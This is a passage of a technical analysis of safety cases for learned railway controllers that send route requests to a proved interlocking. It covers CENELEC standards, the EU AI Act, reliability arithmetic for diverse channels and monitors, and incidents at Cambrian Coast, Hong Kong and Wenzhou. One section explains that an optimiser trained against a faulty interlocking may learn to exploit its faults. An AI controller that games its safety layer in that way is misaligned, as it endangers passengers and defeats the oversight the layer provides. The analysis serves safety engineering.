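Most of these conditions concern what can pass between the controller and the interlocking, so an engineer can check them without understanding the neural network. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, CENELEC's software rules already require that the external interfaces be fully defined and that developers test how the software behaves when it receives inputs outside the specification.

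The fourth condition, which guards against rust on the rails, is harder to enforce at the interface. An ordinary timetable may satisfy it without anyone planning for it, but a controller trained to minimise delay might learn never to use a loop that is rarely useful. The rails in the loop would then rust, even though every request the controller sent was legitimate. The specific safety case therefore has to cover the pattern of traffic as well as the commands.

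Replacing a person with software also changes how the standards classify the task. NEK (2017), the Norwegian publisher of EN 50126, notes that the standard does not allow safety integrity levels (SILs) for non-electronic functions. When a signaller confirms that a train has stopped before releasing its route, that check has no SIL, and the railway relies on training and procedures. If software takes over the check, it becomes an electronic function and may well be given a SIL after a hazard analysis.

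### Mixing software of different integrity

Clause 7.3.4.9 of EN 50716 requires developers to treat software with components of different integrity levels as belonging entirely to the highest level, unless they have evidence that the lower-level components cannot interfere with the higher-level ones. Any software that enforces the separation must itself meet the highest level. If a traffic optimiser ran on the same computer as a SIL 4 interlocking without such evidence, the developers would have to build the optimiser to SIL 4.

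The evidence must show that a lower component cannot change the safety data of a higher one, or use so much processor time or other shared capacity that the higher one becomes unsafe. The developers should also show that the system can reach a safe state in time if it detects interference. Solid State Interlocking avoids much of this problem because the signaller's panel has its own processors.

Non-interference is a narrower property than safety. An optimiser on its own computer may leave the interlocking's memory and timing untouched and still send a valid request that exposes a gap in the rules. Clause 7.3.4.9 does not protect against that, so the protection has to come from the proof of the rules and from the application conditions.

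CENELEC also describes the safety layer itself as a technique, called a "safety bag". This is a monitor on an independent computer, written to a different specification, that ensures the main computer's actions are safe but not necessarily correct. It is only "recommended" at every level from SIL 1 to SIL 4, and none of the approved combinations of techniques includes it. Developers who want to use one to justify weaker main software must make that case at system level, where EN 50126 lets them assign different SILs to well-separated functions.

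Peleska and colleagues describe such a division for trains, with automatic train protection at SIL 4 and the driving software at a lower level.

### What the standards say about AI

EN 50128 mentioned artificial intelligence only as a way to correct faults while a system runs, and graded that use "not recommended" from SIL 1 to SIL 4. The entry in EN 50716 covers artificial intelligence and machine learning in general but keeps the same grades, including no recommendation for or against at Basic Integrity.

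"Not recommended" is not a ban. Developers may use the technique if they record their reasons, and the assessor may accept them. But CENELEC lists four problems that it does not expect existing techniques, or those under development, to solve with confidence:

- The training data must be complete and accurate enough that a situation missing from it is unlikely to occur in service.
- Nobody can analyse the structure of the trained software, so it is unclear how much of its behaviour the tests have covered.
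- The network has only approximated the intended function, and somebody must show that it has learned the right one.
- Small changes to an input, such as a few altered pixels, can completely change the output.

Neural networks conflict with the standard because it expects developers to break each system requirement down into smaller ones and trace each of those to a piece of the design. A network's weights do not correspond to requirements in this way. Peleska and colleagues therefore assess the learned parts of their driverless train under UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products whose examples and checklists are mostly about road vehicles.

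The rules are much more permissive for a learned controller above an interlocking. If the hazard analysis shows that a wrong route request can only cause delay, the controller needs no safety integrity level (SIL), and the CENELEC standards allow it to use machine learning. EN 50716 then requires ordinary quality assurance. The current standards allow this arrangement only because the safety argument has moved to the interlocking and its conditions.

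A draft amendment to EN 50716, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), went out for comment in April 2026. It would add guidance on AI, including generative AI, but no new technical requirements. EVS (2026), the Estonian standards body, says two of its aims are to acknowledge that AI can be useful in areas not critical to safety and to clarify that the "not recommended" grade does not strictly apply to support tools. The rules for tools would then apply to drafts that a language model prepares for human review, while a neural network that performs a SIL 4 function would still be "not recommended".

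Outside the railway sector, ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on functional safety and AI published in January 2024, sorts applications by the role the AI plays. At levels A and B, the AI is part of a safety function or helps engineers develop one. At level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At level D, separation and control of its behaviour prevent it from affecting the safety function. For a route optimiser, level C is a more cautious choice than level D, because the optimiser determines which requests the interlocking has to check and how often.

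The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. They are not sufficient for Class II, but developers can identify other methods that provide the missing evidence. No such methods are known for Class III. As a technical report, it contains guidance but no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification in three parts, which cover requirements, guidance and examples.

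### How the EU AI Act treats railways, power and water

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, record keeping, human oversight, data quality and accuracy. It applies to railways and utilities through different provisions.

Almost none of these duties apply directly to railways, because the Act places the directive on railway interoperability in a group of product laws that keep their own approval systems. Article 106 amends that directive to require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new railway rules about AI safety components. Until the Commission writes those rules, the railway approval process and the CENELEC standards remain the main constraint on a learned component in a train or signalling system.

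For power and water, the duties do apply directly. The Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Railway traffic is not on this list. The amendments of 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the dates:

| Type of high-risk AI | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendments |
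|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, including power and water supply | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under existing product laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The second date means little for railways, because the duties there depend on future railway rules.

Direct regulation under the Act is not necessarily stricter than the railway standards. The Act lets the provider of an AI system for critical infrastructure assess its own compliance without an outside body, whereas a railway supplier needs an independent assessor for any software at SIL 1 or above.

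The Act also depends on the term "safety component", which covers a component that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A learned shield for a power station would clearly qualify. The supplier of an optimiser that runs behind a conventional safety layer could argue that the optimiser's failure endangers nobody, because the layer would stop any dangerous command. If regulators accepted that argument, the high-risk duties would not apply to the optimiser, and safety would depend entirely on the layer stopping every dangerous command.

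### The American comparison

In the United States, the Federal Railroad Administration regulates processor-based signalling under Part 236 of its rules. Subpart H requires a railroad to submit a safety plan for the product and show with a high degree of confidence that it will not increase risk. Unlike ETCS, the rule sets no fixed limit on risk, so the target is easier to meet when the system being replaced is less safe.

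Subpart I covers positive train control, the American form of automatic train protection. It requires the system to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by excessive speed, entry into work zones without permission, and movement through main-line points left in the wrong position. The agency requires an independent assessment only if it decides that the case calls for one, whereas CENELEC requires an assessor for every system with a SIL.

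## How much safety does independence buy?

Suppose two safety systems protect the junction at P, and either can turn the signals red by itself. Each fails on one in a thousand demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the system must act to prevent harm. Both fail together on only one demand in a million if their failures are statistically independent, but not otherwise. If they were independent, a railway could build a very safe system out of two mediocre ones.

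Multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if a failure of one system makes a failure of the other no more likely. But some demands are harder than others. Suppose that 10,000 out of every million demands are hard, perhaps because somebody cancels a route just as two trains arrive. Each system fails on a tenth of the hard demands and on none of the rest, so each still fails on 1,000 in a million. Even if the two systems fail independently on the hard demands, both fail on a hundredth of them, which is 100 demands in a million instead of the one that multiplication predicts.

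### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to the same specification without discussing the work with each other. The programs had to check simulated radar data against 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each had to pass 200 random tests before the main experiment of a million more.

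Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those tests eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and programmers at both universities made the same mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer because the computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson don't blame the specification for either mistake. They caution that their result concerns one small application and doesn't mean that multiple versions are useless.

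Swedish State Railways used two separate programs to control points and signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if their outputs differed. That arrangement gives no protection when both programs produce the same wrong output.

AI has made extra versions easy to produce, but their failures still coincide. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting a single bad program that accounted for more than half of the failures. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each. The worst groups of three still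 failed on 419 tests.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs from twelve language models, many of them small or rather old, on 224 problems. Voting among three programs achieved only 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. The programs' failures coincided even more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. A learned controller that sends odd sequences of requests would give the safety system roughly this kind of input.

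### A simple channel that may be perfect

A railway with a simple interlocking behind a complicated controller can also claim, with a stated probability, that the interlocking has no dangerous design fault. This is a stronger claim than a low failure rate.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012) evaluated such a claim in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. One of them had been involved in assessing the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody expected it to be free of faults, and it was allowed to fail on at most one demand in a thousand. The secondary system was hard-wired and far simpler.

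Call the complicated channel A and the simple one B. B is perfect if it never fails dangerously, however long it operates. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and pB the probability that B is imperfect. Setting hardware failures aside, the derivation takes three lines:

> P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)
>
> = P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect)
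>
> = pA × pB

A perfect B never fails, so both channels can fail only if B is imperfect, which gives the first line. It is an inequality because an imperfect B would still act correctly on many demands, and Littlewood and Rushby give it no credit for those. The second line follows from the definition of conditional probability. The third holds because B's imperfection is the same on every demand, so knowing about it doesn't change the probability that A fails on this one.

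The third line holds because learning that B has a fault somewhere does not make the present demand any harder. The bound therefore still holds despite the 10,000 hard demands in the earlier example. With two ordinary channels, the third line would be wrong, because if B has just failed, the demand is probably a hard one and A is more likely to fail on it too.

If pA and pB are both 10⁻³, the chance that both channels fail on a demand is at most 10⁻⁶. Multiplying two independent failure rates of 10⁻³ gives the same figure, but a pB of 10⁻³ here means a 999 in 1,000 chance that B never fails and a 1 in 1,000 chance that it has a fault and may fail every time A does. If a railway installs the same interlocking software at 500 junctions, a fault in the generic program is present at all 500.

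### Where the probability of imperfection comes from

A system with a valid proof can still be imperfect. The "no collision" invariant at P, for example, missed collisions from behind. So pB has to cover mistakes in the requirements, the proof tools and the model of the equipment.

Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a simple, thoroughly analysed channel, but acknowledge that nobody has experience assessing them. There is little data to help. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complain that nobody records how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

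A developer's track record is also weak evidence that pB is small. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives (n + 1)/(n + 2) as the probability that a method will succeed next time, for an assessor who knows only that it has succeeded n times out of n. After ten perfect interlockings, the chance that the eleventh is imperfect would still be 1 in 12. Reducing that chance to 10⁻³ would take 998 successes, and somebody would have to establish that each of those interlockings was perfect. For now, estimates of pB rest mostly on expert judgement.

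The two channels may also fail for the same reason. The optimiser and the interlocking might read the same faulty track circuit, or their designers might have misunderstood the same requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for such common causes, which gives a bound of roughly C + pA × pB. They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C. With 10⁻³ for each channel, the total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and nearly all of it comes from C, so improving either channel would hardly reduce it.

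Their example of a common cause is an Airbus A340 that ran short of fuel in two engines over Europe in 2005, although it had plenty in other tanks. One computer independently monitored the fuel levels and raised an alarm when they fell too low. But another computer ignored that alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed, and it did not count their fault as a complete failure.

In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues have since extended the two-channel argument to a simple channel that is only "quasi-perfect", meaning it may fail, but extremely rarely.

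### When the controller creates the demands

Both channels at Sizewell are designed to prevent accidents, unlike an optimiser that leaves safety to the interlocking. Suppose the optimiser's designers train it only to reduce delay, with the interlocking in the loop and no penalty for refused requests. It may then request R2 while R1 holds J whenever there is some chance of saving time. Each such request is a demand on the interlocking, and the optimiser has failed on that demand by creating it. So pA is 1, and the bound becomes 1 × pB. If pB is 10⁻³, the bound is one in a thousand, not one in a million.

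If the designers penalised refused requests, the optimiser would probably make fewer of them. But the dangerous requests are the ones that the interlocking wrongly grants, and these incur no penalty unless the simulator detects the resulting collision. A fall in refusals is therefore weak evidence that pA is small for those requests.

Training can also undermine the third line of the derivation. Littlewood and Rushby could assume that a fault in B gives no information about A's behaviour, because A was ordinary engineering. An optimiser trained against a faulty interlocking may learn to use the fault. If it does, it makes more unsafe requests when B is imperfect than when B is perfect, so the product pA × pB is too low. The bound pB still holds, because no conditional probability can exceed 1. To claim a failure probability below pB, engineers would need separate evidence that the controller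 behaves safely without the interlocking's help.

### How often the layer has to act

A failure probability per demand means little until somebody says how often demands occur. The expected number of failures per year is the number of demands per year times the probability of failure on each. The table compares a layer that fails at random on 1 in 10,000 demands with one that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being imperfect:

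| Demands | Expected failures, if it fails on 1 in 10,000 | Chance of any failure in 30 years, if it fails on 1 in 10,000 | Chance of any failure in 30 years, if it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being imperfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a year | One in 10,000 years | 0.3% | At most 0.01% |
| One a day | One in 27 years | 67% | At most 0.01% |
| One an hour | 0.88 a year | Practically 100% | At most 0.01% |

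A signaller might make a dangerous request once a year. If an optimiser made one every hour, a layer that would last 10,000 years on average with the signaller would last about 14 months. The last column does not change, because a perfect layer blocks every dangerous request, however many the controller makes. This is a strong reason to prefer a proved interlocking to one with a good test record when a learned controller sends the requests.

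The figure of 1 in 10,000 may not carry over from one controller to another. Software faults are systematic, so the figure is an average over a particular mix of demands. Littlewood and Strigini note that engineers cannot use a program's measured reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another. If the layer fails on a request, an optimiser that repeats that request will get the same dangerous result every time.

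### Interlockings that work continuously

The probability of failure per demand suits a reactor shutdown system, which acts only after something else has gone wrong. An interlocking controls points and signals continuously, so it can cause an accident without any unsafe request, as the faulty release rule at P showed. Littlewood and Strigini recommend a failure rate per hour for systems that actively control a dangerous process, and the railway's SIL 4 limits are also set per hour.

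For design faults, the rate still depends on how many inputs the system receives. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), use this formula for the probability of at least one failure in t hours, with K inputs per hour and a probability p of failure on each:

> P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt)

When p is small, this is about pKt. An interlocking that receives one request a minute stays within 10⁻⁹ failures per hour if p is below 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹. If an optimiser sends one request a second instead, the same software fails 60 times as often, at 6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is in the SIL 3 band. Limiting the number of requests per second therefore directly reduces the hazard rate.

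This formula treats p as constant, which is optimistic for a learned controller. Butler and Finelli point out that a flaw can corrupt a program's internal state and affect only later outputs. For example, the computer might record one lock in the wrong position after a cancellation, with no effect until a particular request arrived an hour later. Littlewood and Strigini attribute software failures to specific, non-obvious combinations of events, not to overload. They cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each showed up only once in 5,000 years of running.

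A human signaller would almost certainly never meet such a fault, but a learned controller might meet it during training. A thousand simulators, each running 100 times faster than real time, would cover 5,000 years of operation in about 18 days. Engineers could have a separate program check every simulated train movement for collisions, so that the training run also tested the interlocking.

Littlewood and Rushby also have a version of their theorem for a controller that works continuously under a monitor. The rate at which dangerous errors get through is at most the controller's own rate of such errors times the probability that the monitor is imperfect, plus an allowance for equipment the two share. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour would permit the controller one dangerous error in a million hours, or 114 years, which few designers could show for a neural network.

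Monitors can also do harm by intervening when they should not. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor rejected data showing the aircraft rolling faster than 40 degrees per second, because its designers had considered such rates implausible. The aircraft was stalling, and the data was correct. The monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor had not malfunctioned, so a proof that it met its specification would not have helped. An unnecessary intervention is usually less dangerous on a railway, because it just stops the trains.

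### Why testing cannot establish one failure in a billion hours

Testing alone is as impractical here as it was for obstacle detectors. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight would have to be tested for 1.14 million years, on average, before failing once. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

Systems with few inputs are an exception, since a fast computer can run through them much faster than they occur in service. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time to the first failure depends on the input rate as follows:

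| Inputs in service | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| One a minute | 1,900 years |
| One an hour | 31.7 years |
| One a day | 1.3 years |

A quiet junction might receive only a few route requests an hour, so a few hundred computers could in principle finish the testing within weeks or months. Littlewood and Strigini agreed in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that marks each result right or wrong is correct. An interlocking also reacts to thousands of changes in track detection and the points, and its response to a request depends on that history.

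Using several versions of the program does not get around the problem. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider three versions that vote once a second and each fail once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the system fails about 10⁻⁸ times per hour. If their failures are not independent, the rate could be anywhere from 0 to about 10⁻². To narrow that range, engineers would have to show by experiment that no two versions fail together more than about once in a billion hours, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

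A shorter test record supports only a correspondingly short prediction. For an observer with no prior opinion, Littlewood and Strigini derive the probability that a system which has run for t₀ hours without a failure will run for another t:

> t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is 9%. An observer who wants a 50% chance of a billion more hours without a failure has to see a billion such hours first, or have some other reason for confidence.

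### Conservative claims

That other reason is usually expert judgement, and experts can seldom state their beliefs in the detail that a full statistical analysis needs. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, started from a more modest statement, in which an expert claims only limited confidence in a bound. Suppose an expert is 99.9% sure that a layer fails on at most 1 in 10,000 demands. In the worst case consistent with this, the layer fails on exactly 1 in 10,000 demands if the expert is right, and on every demand if the expert is wrong:

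> 0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 0.0011

The layer's failure probability is thus eleven times the figure the expert gave, and most of it comes from the 0.1% of doubt.

Statisticians have developed this into conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states a few beliefs, and the mathematics finds the most pessimistic prediction that fits both those beliefs and the test results. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive worst-case probabilities that software will keep running without failure. The probability of perfection is especially useful here. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that an interlocking is perfect before a failure-free test, and assumes the worst about how often it fails otherwise:

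| Period after the test | Chance of no failure, with no prior opinion | Chance of no failure, if 90% sure of perfection beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| As long as the test | 50% | At least 97% |
| Ten times as long | 9% | At least 93% |
| Any length | Falls towards 0% | At least 90% |

The proof supports the initial 90% confidence, and the test makes it unlikely that the remaining 10% includes a fault that would soon cause a failure. But these gains still fall well short of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and an assessor cannot claim them without good grounds for the 90%.

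The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent of one another. A thousand days in a simulator that replays nearly the same timetable every day provide much less evidence than a thousand independent days would. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses the example of a nuclear protection system to show that this assumption can make an assessment extremely optimistic. The paper's method lets assessors include their doubts about independence in the calculation.

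*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reviews confidence bootstrapping, a way to apply such bounds to self-driving cars. The operator begins with a small deployment, so that little can go wrong, and expands it as failure-free experience raises the guaranteed minimum. A railway could do the same with an optimiser, starting at one junction for a few hours a day. Retraining would make this difficult, because the methods that carry evidence over from an old version to a new one rely on assumptions about the change, for example that it was an improvement. A retrained network may also send requests to the interlocking in sequences that the old one never produced.

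## What went wrong when the safety system's own software or data was at fault?

Littlewood and Rushby's allowance for common causes covers faults that disable a system and its backup together. One such fault occurred on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales in October 2017, when a single software failure removed seven speed restrictions and kept staff from noticing that they were gone. Nobody was hurt, and the investigators' report is unusually detailed.

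### The lost speed restrictions on the Cambrian Coast line

The line has no signals beside the track. Since 2011 a computer called the radio block centre has sent each train its movement authority and speed limits by radio, and equipment on board enforces them. Signallers enter temporary speed restrictions through a separate system, GEST, which passes them to the radio block centre. All seven restrictions in force that October were there to give people at level crossings enough warning of approaching trains.

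RAIB, Britain's rail accident investigator, established this sequence:

1. Just after 23:00 on 19 October, the equipment on a train at Machynlleth requested part of a movement authority that it had already given up and that now belonged to another train. The radio block centre restarted itself, as its programmers had intended for such conflicts, and issued no authorities in the meantime.
2. The restart erased the temporary restrictions, because the centre kept them in volatile memory, which a restart clears. GEST should have sent them again, but it did not.
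3. The signallers compared the GEST screen with a printed list, as their instructions required. The screen showed all seven restrictions with green flags, meaning that they were in force. At about 23:19 the signallers let the trains run again.
4. Three trains crossed the affected line the next morning, and none of their drivers reported a problem. At about 10:02 a fourth train ran at about 80 km/h through a restriction of 30 km/h near a level crossing. Its driver then reported that the cab display was wrong.

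If someone at a crossing can see 200 m along the track, they have 24 seconds to get clear of a train travelling at 30 km/h, but 9 seconds if it is travelling at 80 km/h.

### One thread behind the upload and the check

The GEST server runs several threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time. One exchanges messages with the radio block centre and another with the signallers' screen. The "Operation thread" passes data between these two and compares what the signallers entered with what the centre holds.

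The Operation thread had stopped, and nothing monitored it. The other two threads kept sending a message every half second to confirm their connections were intact, so no alarm sounded. The screen received new data only when something changed, so it kept showing the restrictions from before the restart.

RAIB considers a corrupted database the probable cause. GEST stores each restriction as two records with the same identity code, one in kilometres for the signallers and one as a distance from a trackside transmitter for the trains. In laboratory tests, the thread stopped if the codes didn't match when a standby server took over and read the database. An error message then appeared briefly on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally works. After that, everything would have seemed normal until the radio block centre next restarted. The previous restart, on 27 September, had gone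 correctly, so any corruption went unnoticed for at most 22 days. The investigators could not confirm this because staff had deleted the database and overwritten the event log while restoring the service.

The designers, at the manufacturer Ansaldo STS, knew that GEST was not dependable enough by itself. They had built it to SIL 2, but enforcing a speed limit is a SIL 4 function, so they relied on the signallers' check to make up the difference. The failure rates that EN 50129 allows at these two levels differ by a factor of 100, so the check would have had to catch about 99 out of every 100 failed reloads. A careful person with a printed list of seven restrictions might manage that, provided the screen shows what the radio block centre actually holds. When the Operation thread stopped, the screen could not show this, so the check could not catch the failed reload.

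### How the fault passed every review

No document required the data for the screen to take a different path from the upload. Ansaldo engineers in France wrote the software requirements, and colleagues in Spain wrote the program. An original system requirement was for the radio block centre to send all its restrictions repeatedly and for the screen to update from them, but the software requirements had no matching entry. RAIB thinks the Spanish team probably never knew that the two paths had to be separate.

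The safety analysis required the screen always to agree with the radio block centre, but the validation test for this requirement did not check what happened if part of the software failed.

The independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, came close to finding the problem. The Welsh version of GEST was based on one for a French high-speed line, and the assessor raised an objection in its most serious category because it had seen no full independent assessment of the French version. Ansaldo replied that the French railway, SNCF, had not asked for a product safety case, and instead sent SNCF's review of the whole signalling system. The assessor accepted this and closed the objection.

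Before the French line opened, however, Ansaldo altered its radio block centre to keep temporary restrictions in non-volatile memory, which survives a restart. It did this so that maintenance staff at another location would not have to confirm the restrictions after every restart. The change also removed the hazard, although that was not its purpose. Ansaldo could have made the same change in Wales but thought it unnecessary because the signallers were already checking.

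The Welsh line received non-volatile memory in May 2022, four and a half years after the incident. Stewart (2024), in *RAIB Report*, gives the British rail regulator's reasons for closing the matter. Tests showed the old failure could no longer happen, but they were not a significant part of the case for the software as a whole, because testing cannot guarantee how software will behave. That case relied on compliance with EN 50126, EN 50128 and EN 50129. Earlier editions of those standards had also governed the original project, so compliance alone is not very reassuring. The new memory is better evidence, because the restrictions no longer depend on a successful reload.

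Stewart also reproduces a comparison by the operator of HS1, the British high-speed line to the Channel Tunnel. On HS1, the interlocking stores the temporary restrictions. When the signallers' control system restarts, it reads the current state from the interlocking, so the screen does not rely on an old copy.

### What a proof of GEST would have needed

A model of a single restriction shows which proof would have exposed the fault. The restriction is "loaded" if the radio block centre holds it and "shown" if the signallers' screen displays it as in force. At the start, the restriction is both loaded and shown, and the thread is running.

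| Step | Allowed when | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Radio block centre restarts | Always | The restriction is no longer loaded. If the thread is running, it is no longer shown either |
| GEST reloads | The thread is running | The restriction is loaded and shown |
| Signaller lets trains run | The restriction is shown | Trains run |
| Thread stops | Always | The thread is no longer running |

The signallers' check works only if this invariant holds:

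> shown implies loaded

The property always holds without the last row, but with it a model checker would find a violation in two steps: the thread stops, and then the radio block centre restarts. The restriction is still shown but no longer loaded, and the signaller may let trains run.

Somebody would have had to include the last row, though, and Ansaldo's hazard analysis had overlooked that failure. A proof that assumed every thread keeps running would have succeeded and given false confidence. Proving the interlocking correct would not have helped either, because on this line it does not handle temporary restrictions. RAIB describes no mathematical proof of GEST, which ran on a commercial platform with an off-the-shelf database.

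A simple experiment would also have exposed the failure before the line opened, if anyone had thought to run it. After the incident, Ansaldo's engineers reproduced the failure by stopping the thread on a replica of the system.

### A third computer in Hong Kong

In Wales, the standby server could receive bad data from the main one. Engineers in Hong Kong tried to prevent that problem but introduced a different one.

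Two trains with no passengers on board collided on a crossover outside Hong Kong's Central station at 2:44 am on 18 March 2019, while the metro operator MTR was replacing the signalling on its Tsuen Wan Line. One was entering the station at 19 km/h and the other was leaving at 31 km/h. Both drivers went to hospital and left the same day. The railway regulator, the Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD), published its findings in *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019).

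Signalling systems of this type normally have two computers for each section of line. Computer A is in control, and computer B keeps an identical copy of its data so that it can take over at once. MTR's contract also required a computer C, in case both failed. If C had copied everything, corrupted data that stopped A and B could have stopped C too. The contractor, a joint venture of Alstom and Thales, therefore left six kinds of data out of C's copy, including those on points, signals and "conflict zones", where the paths of two trains cross and only one train may enter at a time. C was supposed to rebuild the missing data from the trackside equipment when it took over.

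The contractor made this change in July 2017 and introduced a programming error with it. When C took control, it did not run the routine that rebuilt the conflict zones, so it had no conflict zone for the crossover at Central.

MTR's investigators list three errors in their report, which appears in the Legislative Council's *2019年3月18日港鐵荃灣綫新信號系統測試事故* (2019). One was the faulty routine. Another was that the contractor had not recorded in its design documents that C would no longer receive the conflict zones, so nobody wrote a test for the zones. The third was that nothing in the program stopped C from taking control without the zones.

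Their timeline shows how ordinary the final steps were:

- **2:34** Staff switched off A and B to practise a double failure with 34 trains. C took over, cancelled all routes and stopped every train, as designed.
- **2:41:32** After the takeover, a traffic controller had to restart each train individually. The controller now gave the command to a train at platform 2 of Central, and C set its route out of the station.
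- **2:43:53** The controller lifted a rule about the order in which trains used the platforms, so that a waiting train could enter the empty platform 1.
- **2:44:01** C set a conflicting route for the waiting train, and both trains moved off automatically.

The driver of the incoming train saw the other train and pressed the emergency stop, but too late. According to Legislative Council papers, the investigators thought the traffic controller had followed normal procedures and could hardly have intervened in time.

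### Why the tests in Hong Kong missed it

The contractor had tested takeovers by C since October 2018, but never with a full set of conflicting routes. All three computers ran the same software, and a hardware plug set each one's role. Because the common software had passed many simulations, the contractor did not repeat them on C. But the fault was in a part of the data handling where C differed from A and B.

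Leaving out data might protect C from corrupted data, but not from a mistake in the software it shared with A and B.

According to EMSD, the contractor's risk assessment did not fully cover the third computer, although the design was unique. After the collision, engineers ran the same software version through the same events in simulators in Hong Kong and Toronto, and the simulated trains collided too. The simulators could therefore have revealed the error, but nobody had tried this case. Roderick Smith, a railway safety expert who advised the regulator, pointed out that such simulations depend on what their authors imagine when assessing the risks.

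Unlike the assessor in Wales, MTR's independent assessor kept objecting. It warned in October 2018 that weaknesses in the safety process could lead to an accident. In February 2019, and again 13 days before the collision, it said it was not convinced the system fully met international standards. It had found that engineers were still discovering potentially dangerous faults in the core software after the software had been certified as safe. MTR postponed the opening by six months but continued the night exercises. The assessor's contract covered safety in passenger service, not during exercises, and EMSD's experts found no clear advice to stop the exercises.

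An independent review of the software, planned for February 2019, was also unfinished. EMSD thought completing the review might have revealed the error, but the department's consultants were doubtful.

EMSD reports no formal proof of the part that failed. A proof of the obvious rule might not have helped anyway. Suppose the rule is:

> For every conflict zone z, at most one train has permission to enter z.

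If the computer's list of conflict zones is empty, this statement is vacuously true, meaning it holds whatever the trains do. A prover would accept it even though the trains could still collide. The proof must also require that the list contain every conflict zone on the approved track plan before the computer grants any route. A start-up check for this, with C refusing control if a zone was missing, would have kept the trains stationary.

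By 2021 the plan was to open the line with only A and B. The Legislative Council's *Updated background brief on upgrading signalling system for railway lines* (2021) records the government's promise that C would not be used in passenger service unless it was safe. MTR had wanted C so that trains could keep running if A and B both failed. Without C, the trains stop when both fail, which is disruptive but safe.

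### The green signal at Wenzhou

The collision near Wenzhou in eastern China on 23 July 2011 was far worse. A high-speed train ran into the back of another. Yang and Cao (2012) report 40 dead and 172 injured. China's government published its report that December.

At about 7:30 that evening, lightning struck a metal box of signalling equipment beside the track. It blew a fuse, which cut off communication and froze a signal on green, according to MCLC's *Wenzhou rail disaster essay*. The trade magazine Railway Gazette, summarising the official report, says the fuse was in an LKD2-T1 signalling unit and that its failure appears to have disabled the track circuit detection. The signal therefore stayed green with a train on the track beyond it. A station technician noticed three faulty signals nearby but missed the one that was wrongly green.

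That oversight is understandable, since a signal stuck on green looks like a working signal showing green. Five days after the accident, the head of the Shanghai Railway Bureau said the signal had failed to change from green to red, Railway Gazette reported. The official report, quoted by Han (2012), blamed "serious design flaws" in the train control system, along with inadequate procedures and a poor emergency response.

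A track circuit on its own fails safely when it loses power, but at Wenzhou equipment somewhere between the track and the signal did not preserve that protection. If the equipment had treated the loss of detection as a train on the line, the signal would have turned red and traffic would have stopped.

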